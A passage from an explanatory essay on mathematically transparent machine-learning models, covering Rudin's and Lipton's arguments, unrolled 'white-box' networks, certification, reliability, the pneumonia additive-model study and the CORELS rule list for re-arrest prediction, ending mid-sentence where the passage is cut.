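# Mathematically transparent models: the argument for them, and what transparency delivers in practice

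## What mathematically transparent models are, and the argument for them

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to past examples. A bank might fit one to old loans to predict whether a new applicant will repay, and a hospital might fit one to old patient records to predict who is in danger. In a mathematically transparent model, the form of the function is explicit enough for each part to have a stated mathematical role. The usual examples are a weighted sum, a sum of curves and a short tree of yes-or-no questions. Some researchers also include neural networks in which each layer carries out one step of a known procedure. A black-box model is one whose parts have no stated meaning that a person can use, even if every parameter can be inspected. The standard example is an ordinary deep neural network,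 the kind used for image recognition and chatbots.

Much of the argument for transparent models comes from two works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read from the start, instead of fitting a black box and then explaining it. In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, including Yi Ma (2026), want to keep deep networks but derive them from an equation.

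Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretable models to a mismatch between how models are scored and what their users care about. Developers score a model on how well it predicts examples held back from training. The people who use it also care about things that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as whether a hiring model is fair and lawful, or whether a model will still work after conditions change.

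### From input to output in four kinds of model

Suppose a lender knows three things about an applicant: the number of late payments, the debt ratio (the share of the available credit that the applicant is using) and the years of credit history. A linear rule multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The lender might score applicants as 2 − 0.5 × late payments − 3 × debt ratio + 0.1 × years of history (the weights here are invented) and approve any score above zero. An applicant with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.4 and ten years of history scores 2 − 1 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.8 and gets the loan. Logistic regression, a standard model of this type for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the same score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), or 0.69 in this case. When there are only a few weights, all small whole numbers, the rule becomes a points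 table that someone can fill in by hand. Rudin notes that doctors have devised hundreds of these tables.

An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a learned curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The lender could plot each curve. The curve for debt ratio might stay flat up to 0.3 and then drop steeply, which a single weight cannot express. Some versions add a few terms of the form f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other.

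A decision tree asks a series of questions and gives the answer at the end of the branch:

- More than two late payments?
  - Yes: refuse.
  - No: debt ratio above 0.5?
    - No: approve.
    - Yes: eight or more years of history?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.

The same applicant answers no, then no, and gets the loan after two questions.

A deep network passes the input through many layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them, and bends the sums with a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, layer ℓ computes

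zˡ⁺¹ = σ(Wˡzˡ + bˡ)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is often the function max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ the whole stack would collapse into one linear rule. With it, the network can fit almost any pattern, and training consists of starting from random weights and nudging all of them, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the error.

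### Visible parameters and understood parameters

The formula for a deep network is just as explicit as the formula for a linear rule, and anyone who has the weights can print them. A tiny example shows why that gets a reader less far than it seems to. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

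All eight parameters are given: four input weights (each equal to 1), two offsets (0 and −1) and two output weights (1 and −2). In a linear rule, the sign of x₁'s weight would show whether switching on x₁ raises or lowers the output. Here a reader has to compute the output for each combination of inputs to find out.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
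| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network detects whether exactly one input is on, so x₁ raises the output when x₂ is off and lowers it when x₂ is on. No single parameter represents this dependence. The size of a parameter is also a poor guide to what the network computes. Multiplying every parameter inside the second hidden unit by 10 and changing its output weight from −2 to −0.2 leaves the network's output the same for every possible input.

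With some effort, a reader can work out that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and that h₂ equals 1 only when both are. But the reader has to supply that interpretation, and nothing guarantees that a trained network has one as neat. Checking every case also quickly becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no inputs give more than a billion rows. Buchanan and colleagues, who build such networks for a living, concede that it is unclear what mathematical function each layer performs in networks of practical size.

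### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated three properties that the word had been covering.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human attention is limited enough that people could disagree only over a few orders of magnitude. He adds that a tree may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only ten questions, so a person can easily simulate one prediction and still be unable to hold the whole model in mind.

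A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might contain the patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, or a weight might give the strength of association between debt and default. The inputs must be meaningful, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms (2018)* gives the additive model as an example that mostly meets these requirements.

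Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee this in advance for deep networks.

Later writers have used this last term more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to any model that a user can inspect through mathematical analysis, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for an open mathematical path from input to output. Taken literally, the second definition would include the deep network above, since anyone with the weights can trace its path from input to output. Lipton's sense is more useful because it refers to a property that linear models have and ordinary networks lack.

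Researchers also disagree about how the properties fit together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that sorts the field into a taxonomy, treats them as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, the rule "column 17 plus twice column 42" takes seconds to simulate, but its parts are unintelligible because the columns are anonymous.

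Measurement is even less standardized. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) says simulatability can be tested by checking whether a person can reproduce a model's output within a reasonable time and margin of error, but it finds no agreed protocol for the test. One earlier experiment measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output, while the 2020 paper used multiple-choice questions about formulas. Decomposability has no standard test either.

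All of these properties belong to a model's mathematical form, which is separate from whether the model is published. Rudin uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. She considers COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, to be only the secret kind, because its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company released it. Posting every weight of a deep network online, by contrast, does very little to make the network comprehensible.

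### Inspection

People who recommend transparent models tend to combine three claims. The inspection claim is that explicit structure lets a reader find out what the model relies on. The certification claim is that explicit structure makes it feasible to prove things about the model. The reliability claim is that a model of known structure will behave less surprisingly on new or hostile inputs. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the other two.

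Rudin's argument is strongest on inspection. She criticizes post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for a model's output. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model works, since it might reach the same answers from different inputs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) raises the same worry in philosophers' terms, arguing that the explanation shows only one way the black box might work, which may not be how it actually works.

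Some explanations also give too little detail to be useful. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Rudin reproduces an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a single photograph. The maps show which pixels matter, but not how the classifier uses them.

Her positive case comes from her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using accounting records dating back to the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The large gains came from reading the models to find problems in the data, fixing them and fitting the models again. From this she draws her best-known conclusion, that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. People often repeat this claim without its limits.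 She makes it chiefly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of patient measurements, and denies only that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without loss of accuracy.

She grants that such models are harder to build, because they require subject knowledge and finding a good small model is computationally hard. She answers that an analyst's time matters little compared with a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health. She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

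Recent evidence counts slightly against Rudin's position. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model fitted directly to the same outcome. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The study also turned explanations of the black box back into predictors, which lost little accuracy, so a black box plus explanations did well on its datasets. It describes the results as leaning away from Rudin without settling the question, which seems right. The 0.017 gap is real but small, and it comes from the kind of one-shot comparison on a fixed dataset that she considers unrepresentative.

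While building the same study's test of LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model around it, the researchers read the wrong entry in its output and inverted every explanation. They caught the mistake during development, but it illustrates her complaint that a black box with an explainer gives people two things to debug.

Lipton had raised the main difficulty with the inspection claim two years before Rudin wrote. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable. One with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable, because a reader may understand a weight but not the input it multiplies. Linear models often need such engineering to match a network that works on raw or lightly processed data, whose inputs are at least meaningful. Lipton thinks a large enough linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could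 each be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Weights can mislead even when the inputs are easy to understand. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The sign of the weight describes this model with this set of inputs, but a reader who sees only the sign can easily mistake it for a fact about vaccines.

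Rudin's and Lipton's positions are closer than they look. Rudin argues that models should have meaningful inputs, and usually few of them, because people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Lipton's objection applies to calling a model interpretable just because it is linear or a tree, not to the models Rudin recommends.

### Networks by deduction

Buchanan and colleagues try to extend the argument for transparency to images, speech and language, which need models too large to read. They object to how engineers design networks. Since AlexNet, the image classifier whose success set off the current wave of deep learning, engineers have revised nearly every component (activation functions, skip connections, normalisation, pooling) by trying variants and keeping what worked. Some now let a computer search through architectures at random. Buchanan and colleagues call this approach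 inductive. They propose to work deductively, by first stating what a good internal representation is and then deriving the network that produces it.

Their objective is a quantity they call information gain, or rate reduction. Roughly, it compares two ways of encoding the data. One treats all the examples as a single cloud of points and asks how many bits it takes to describe the cloud to a given precision. The other describes each class separately. The objective is the difference,

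ΔR(Z) = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z)

and it is large when the classes spread out from one another while each class stays compact. One can increase ΔR by taking small uphill steps, and the key move is to make each step a layer:

Zˡ⁺¹ ∝ Zˡ + η × (gradient of ΔR at Zˡ)

where η is the size of the step and the symbol ∝ means that each result is rescaled to unit length. This is algorithm unrolling: building a network so that each layer is one step of an optimisation algorithm. The resulting network, ReduNet, has a stated reason for its depth (more layers, more steps) and for the operations inside each layer.

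The derivation can also account for designs that engineers had found by experiment. If a signal and all its shifted copies must belong to the same class, the matrices in each layer automatically take a form that amounts to convolution, the sliding-filter operation central to standard image networks.

A table comparing conventional deep networks with ReduNets labels the former "black box" and the latter "white box". By Lipton's measures, ReduNet is more transparent than an ordinary network, but not fully transparent. A person can say what every layer is for, which no one can do for an ordinary network. But nobody could step through ReduNet by hand, and the individual numbers inside it need not correspond to anything a human would name. The pure version also reportedly takes a lot of computation and might need thousands of layers. More practical designs from the same researchers, including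 a transformer called CRATE, keep the derived structure but learn the parameters from data by the usual training method.

That compromise is common in the field. *Deep Unfolding* (2025), a review of algorithm unrolling, says that unrolling retains the interpretability of classical solvers. But the variants it covers range from learning the parameters of the objective, to adding learned correction terms, to replacing the algorithm's internal calculations with small neural modules. The last keeps the outline of the algorithm but puts a black box inside each step. Networks "derived from an equation" therefore differ in how much of the derivation survives training, which has to be checked for each one.

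### Certification

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property. The most common property is stability, which means that changing a particular input x by any δ up to a given size ε leaves the model's answer f(x) the same. In symbols, f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For the lender's linear rule, the proof takes one line. The applicant scored 0.8 against a cut-off of zero, and the weight on debt ratio is −3, so a rise of d in the ratio lowers the score by 3d. The approval therefore stands for any rise smaller than 0.8/3, or about 0.27. If all the inputs can change at once, each by up to ε, the score can shift by at most ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₚ|), so the decision cannot change if the score is further than that from the cut-off. The proof is far harder for a deep network, because each hidden unit may switch between zero and non-zero as the inputs change. With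 n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

So explicit structure does make some proofs easy. But being able to read a model, and see what it does, including what is unwelcome, doesn't mean one can certify it. The decision tree discussed earlier grants a loan to an applicant with two late payments and refuses one with three. Anyone can see this by reading the tree, and no certificate can exist that one more late payment leaves the first applicant's result unchanged, because it does change.

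It is also worth asking what a given proof is about. Rudin describes the search for a small logical model, such as a tree or a list of if-then rules, as the problem of minimising

(share of training examples that the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the accuracy that one would give up to make the model smaller by one condition. At λ = 0.01, an extra condition has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do equally well. Her group's algorithm, CORELS, finds a list of rules that provably minimises this sum, and did so in under a minute on a criminal-justice dataset from Florida. That is an achievement, since the problem is hard in general. But the proof concerns training. It guarantees that no other rule list of the permitted kind strikes a better balance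 between error and size on those records, and leaves open how the list will treat a slightly altered input or next year's defendants. The guarantee that a linear model converges to a unique solution is likewise a fact about fitting.

### Reliability

Distribution shifts and adversarial examples can both cause problems for a model after training. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital may buy new X-ray equipment, or a shop may stock new products and its customers' tastes may change. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift, because people act on its predictions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model err. The best-known examples are photographs that look unaltered to a person but that a deep network misclassifies, often with a confidence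 score above 99%.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the most careful argument that transparency is relevant to these problems. He starts from the point that every estimate of error depends on assumptions. Even the simplest estimate, the success rate on held-out test data, assumes that the data will not change significantly, which the test itself cannot justify. Judging a model's reliability therefore requires knowing its assumptions, by which he means everything needed to reproduce its predictions.

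Logistic regression has a short list of assumptions. The inputs define the model, and the data then determine the best weights uniquely, so the weights don't count as extra assumptions. The list for a deep network is enormous because the result may depend on the random starting weights and other details of training. Nobody has found simple rules for which details matter, so all of them have to be included. Scorzato argues that if no human can take in the assumptions, it becomes hard to say what is being assessed for reliability. He therefore concludes that interpretability is a precondition for assessing reliability.

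He also argues, more practically, that a model with named, measurable inputs can come with a statement of where it applies, such as to adults in a certain age range or to debt ratios within certain limits. The user can then withhold a prediction when a case falls outside those limits. Deep networks practically never come with such a statement, because their appeal is that nobody has to specify which features they use.

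Scorzato explicitly distinguishes interpretability from simulatability. Much of modern science relies on computer calculations that no expert could follow step by step, but he still considers it interpretable because a few equations determine the whole calculation. In his view, interpretability depends on having few assumptions, however long the calculation is. Networks derived from an equation could therefore qualify as interpretable, provided that their training turns out not to depend on many further details.

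Transparency is a precondition for assessing a model's reliability, but it doesn't make the model reliable. Scorzato's example is Newton's laws, which are about as transparent as a theory can be and passed every test for two centuries before physicists found where they fail. He doesn't dismiss deep networks for their complexity, since for most of what they do nobody has a simpler model to compare them with. Where someone can check each answer independently, as with candidate drugs or suggested code, he is content to rely on that check.

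A stability certificate leaves the same gap, because it guarantees that the answer stays the same under small changes, but the answer can still be wrong. If the economy worsens and people with that applicant's record start to default, the lender's rule will keep approving them, and the proof of its stability will still hold.

Lipton gives a real example of a model that is transparent but can be unreliable. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its scores with logistic regression and has cited interpretability as a reason for the choice. Borrowers can manipulate several of the inputs. For example, they can lower their debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, although they are no better able to repay. FICO and the credit bureau Experian both suggest guides to improving one's rating. In the invented rule above, an applicant with three late payments,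 a debt ratio of 0.6 and five years of history scores −0.8 and is turned down. If the card company doubles the limit, the ratio drops to 0.3, the score rises to 0.1 and the loan is approved. The FICO case shows that a readable model can be gamed, but Lipton doesn't say how much accuracy the real scores lose this way.

Rudin responds to the general worry about gaming by arguing that if people can game a score, its designers probably chose the wrong inputs. Publishing the score, she says, would push them towards measures that a person can improve only by becoming more creditworthy. This is sensible advice to designers, but it gives up the strong form of the reliability claim, because protection against gaming now comes from well-chosen inputs, and transparency helps only by making bad choices easier to spot.

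*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues for a more modest version of the claim, that simple models are easy to correct when the data shift because a small amount of new data is enough to refit them, while large models are hard to recalibrate. It also predicts that by 2029, in prospective trials across several hospitals, black-box foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data) will often fail to beat simple bedside scores by a clinically significant margin on common tasks such as predicting death, readmission or sepsis. It sets that margin at 0.05 of AUC. Many high-stakes fields don't publish tests on shifted data, so the synthesis behind this forecast leaves them out.

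## Two models that can be read in full: pneumonia risk and re-arrest

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on real patients, because a less accurate model, made up of if-then rules, had a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

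The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent asthmatics home, without the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually aggressive care, so a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

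Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), who recount this episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and record 46 things about each, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model adds terms for pairs of inputs to the usual sum of curves:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

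Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone, and each pairwise term fᵢⱼ is a surface that the team plots as a heat map. The left-hand side is the log odds of death, a rescaled probability that equals the sum of the terms.

The curves come from many small decision trees. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm picks one input, such as age, fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors using only that input, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. It then does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the age trees add up to one curve that a person can plot. The team repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the patients, averaged the curves and drew error bars from their spread.

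After fitting the single curves, the algorithm ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the leftover error they explain. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs. The team kept ten, choosing that number by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest). The whole model is therefore 56 graphs. Models of this type are now usually called explainable boosting machines, or EBMs.

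The team also fitted the model to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs on held-out patients:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (an average of many deep trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
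| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The gaps between models on pneumonia are small, and the test set of 4,352 patients contained only about 470 deaths, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Doctors had cut each continuous measurement into ranges for the logistic regression model, such as ages 40 to 54, which explains part of the additive model's lead over it. When the team gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of the difference between the two.

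### One patient's score

The numbers below are invented, except for the baseline, which is close to the real one and corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The patient is 82 and has asthma.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 82 | +0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| High blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney trouble) | +0.4 |
| Fast breathing | +0.3 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 |
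| All other terms | 0.0 |
| Total | −1.5 |

A total of −1.5 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%. If a doctor sets the asthma curve to zero, the total becomes −1.2 and the probability 23%. If the doctor redraws the curve so that asthma adds 0.3, the total becomes −0.9 and the probability 29%. A hospital that admits everyone above 20% would send this patient home under the original model and admit her under either edited version.

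### What editing the asthma curve repairs

In the real model, the asthma graph showed the same drop in risk that had caused trouble in the 1990s, and the team found it just by looking. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. Both conditions lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and nobody had noticed either effect in the original study. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Someone had entered every normal or unmeasured rate as zero. These discoveries are good evidence for the inspection claim, since a table of AUCs would have revealed none of them.

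The edit is easy because Caruana and colleagues centre every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. But the edit can't show how often asthmatics die of pneumonia when they get ordinary care, because the hospitals rarely gave them only that. Setting the curve to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference, and a redrawn curve is only as accurate as the doctor's guess.

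The pattern may also remain in other curves. If asthmatics often have chronic lung disease too, the curve for chronic lung disease may have absorbed some of the effect of intensive care, and editing the asthma term would not remove it. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because retraining would shift more of the asthma effect into the correlated curves.

The model predicts who dies under the care that hospitals gave, but the admissions decision depends on who would die at home. That mismatch can affect any of the 56 graphs, and a doctor will catch it only where a graph looks medically wrong. Doctors would probably miss a curve that slightly understated a risk but still ran in the direction they expect. Held-out data wouldn't expose the problem either, because the test patients went to the same hospitals and got the same treatment. Correcting the asthma curve will therefore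 probably make the model's test score slightly worse.

Reading every graph also depends on the model being small. The readmission model has 3,956 inputs and over 4,400 terms. The team sorted the terms by how much they added to a given patient's risk and showed the top six for each of three patients, rather than going through them all. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year, which makes the prediction easy to accept. The model is still decomposable in Lipton's vocabulary, but no one could simulate it.

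### Equally accurate curves that disagree

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, used several algorithms to fit generalized additive models (GAMs) to the same data and compared the curves. One dataset had six inputs for each of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Four of the algorithms predicted re-offending with average AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, and each algorithm's AUC varied by more than that 0.003 range across random splits of the data.

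Their curves nevertheless differed for race and length of stay. Race strongly affected predicted risk in a spline model, which builds each curve from smooth pieces, but had practically no effect in a variant of the EBM that at each step adjusts the curve for whichever input reduces the error most. Length of stay greatly increased predicted risk in the spline model but made no difference in a model that penalises changes in the curve.

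The disagreement over race comes from how each algorithm divides credit between correlated inputs. If race is correlated with the number of prior offences, a greedy algorithm, which fits the strongest input first, will fit the curve for priors and leave little error for race to explain. The standard EBM cycles through all the inputs, so race gets some of the credit. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the causes. They prefer the standard version for finding bias, since the greedy one may hide a racial pattern inside other inputs.

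The greedy version also did worse on some small groups. On census income data, its prediction loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people. The same comparison on the Florida data used 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants and gave opposite results for the two groups, so it is weak evidence.

The choice of algorithm also affects the shape of the curves. In records from intensive care units, the tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively once their blood pressure passes these round numbers, which is plausible. But they also ran a simulation in which they generated the deaths from a smooth curve, and the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the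 apparent effect of treatment may therefore be an artifact of the algorithm.

The general name for the problem of correlated inputs is concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines it as a situation in which some function of one input is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over j ≠ i

An invented example shows the damage. Suppose every defendant has exactly twice as many arrests as convictions. Then the following rules give the same score to every defendant:

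- 0.2 × arrests
- 0.4 × convictions
- 0.5 × arrests − 0.6 × convictions

Someone who reads the third rule would conclude that convictions lower the risk. No amount of data of this kind could show which rule is right, although the rules would give different predictions for a defendant who broke the pattern.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems et al., 2023) proposes penalising correlation between the fitted curves during training, and claims that this makes the curves more stable without much loss of accuracy. The stability is useful, but it comes from adding a preference for one kind of answer. The data still don't determine which of two nearly interchangeable inputs matters.

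Researchers call the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model of the permitted kind, the set contains every f of that kind with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, for some small tolerance ε. When the set is large, the curves a reader sees describe one model exactly, but whether they describe anything about patients or defendants depends on whether the other models have similar curves. Caruana and colleagues had already warned against reading their graphs as evidence of causes, but people still do.

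### A rule list for re-arrest

Florida data from the same source gave Rudin's group its best-known example. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, applied their CORELS algorithm to 6,907 people in Broward County who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical result was this list:

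1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 with two or three priors, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Across ten splits of the data into training and test records, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is well within the variation between splits (about 1.8 percentage points), so the two were about equally accurate. Both did fairly poorly, since predicting no new charge for every defendant would be right 54% of the time.

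Only matching the rule list's accuracy still reflects poorly on COMPAS, whose questionnaire has over 130 items, many of them hard to verify. Logistic regression, random forests and six other methods were no more accurate than the rule list either. An even shorter list, using only age and priors, reached similar accuracy.

### How the search proves that no list is better

CORELS minimises the sum described earlier, training error plus a penalty λ for each rule. For the Florida data, λ was 0.005. There were about 122 candidate conditions, each combining at most two facts about the defendant. That gives 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and over 200 million lists of four, so checking every list quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer.

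The algorithm uses a method called branch and bound, which builds lists from the top down and abandons a partial list once it can prove that no continuation will succeed. The proof relies on the fact that the first matching rule decides each case. If the opening rules misclassify some defendants, nothing further down the list can put that right. So for a partial list with K rules,

lower bound = (share of all records that these K rules get wrong) + λK

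and every list that begins with those rules must have a total at least this large.

For example (with invented error rates), suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of the records wrong. Its total is 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355. The algorithm then reaches a partial list whose two rules already get 35% of all the records wrong. Its lower bound is 0.35 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.36, so no list that begins with those two rules can have a total below 0.355. With 122 conditions to choose from, the algorithm can discard all 120 three-rule lists that begin this way, all 14,280 four-rule lists and everything longer, without evaluating any of them.

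Several further tricks shrink the search:

- Each rule must cover at least a share λ of the records, about 31 people here, because otherwise deleting it would improve the total.
- When the same rules appear in a different order, only the best ordering needs to stay in play.
- If two defendants have identical inputs but different outcomes, any list must get one of them wrong, and the algorithm can count that error in advance.

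When no partial list remains, the best complete list found so far is optimal. Most of the search time goes into proving this. In an experiment on police stops in New York, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about 0.008 seconds and took another 70 seconds to rule out all the others. With λ at 0.0025, which permits longer lists, the whole search took nearly half an hour.

### What the proof leaves out

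The proof covers one set of training records, one value of λ and the lists that can be built from those 122 conditions. A better list might exist if the ages were grouped differently. Because the proof concerns only training, the evidence that the list works on new defendants is its 66.5% accuracy on held-out records, which is the same kind of evidence available for any black box. Those records came from the same county and the same two years, so they can't show how well the list would work if policing, sentencing or the population changed.

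The proof also doesn't depend on how the records came about. The outcome being predicted is a new charge, which depends on what police and prosecutors do as well as on what the defendant does. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will collect more priors and more new charges for the same conduct. CORELS would count those extra charges as extra risk, find the list that best predicts them, and correctly certify that list as optimal.

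When Angelino and colleagues made race available as an input, none of the optimal lists used it. The work on additive models gives a reason for caution here, since a sparse model can leave out race while other inputs carry the same information. The lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants much more often than for white defendants. ProPublica, the news organisation that had obtained the data, accused COMPAS of racial bias largely because of this pattern. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), which could produce the pattern without any use of race.

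They claim only that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the rules, not that their lists are fair. That seems right, since anyone can see that the list depends heavily on priors and ask whether priors measure conduct or policing. People who want to have the same argument about COMPAS have to start by guessing about the formula.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit a dataset about equally well, to explain why simple models are so often about as accurate as complex ones. If the set is large and varied, there is a good chance that it contains at least one simple model. The argument is most persuasive when the outcome is hard to predict. In Broward County, no method predicted re-arrest correctly much more than two-thirds of the time, and a list of three rules could match that. But a large set might contain no simple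 model, and someone has to search for one to find out.

The idea that simple models do nearly as well predates this debate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, which found that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether 90% is good enough depends on the problem, and accurate additive models have since made the gap much smaller.

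On the ten datasets that Chang and colleagues used, the EBM and boosted trees both averaged an AUC of 0.866, while random forests averaged 0.855. But on one set of intensive-care records, the random forest reached 0.860 and no additive model got above 0.835.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, notes a limitation that could produce gaps like this. Additive models usually include only a few interactions, each between two inputs, whereas decision trees can handle more complicated ones. For example, if an outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of three switches are on, no sum of curves and pairwise surfaces can predict it, because knowing the positions of any two switches doesn't help predict the outcome.

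Larger and more recent comparisons mostly find a tie:

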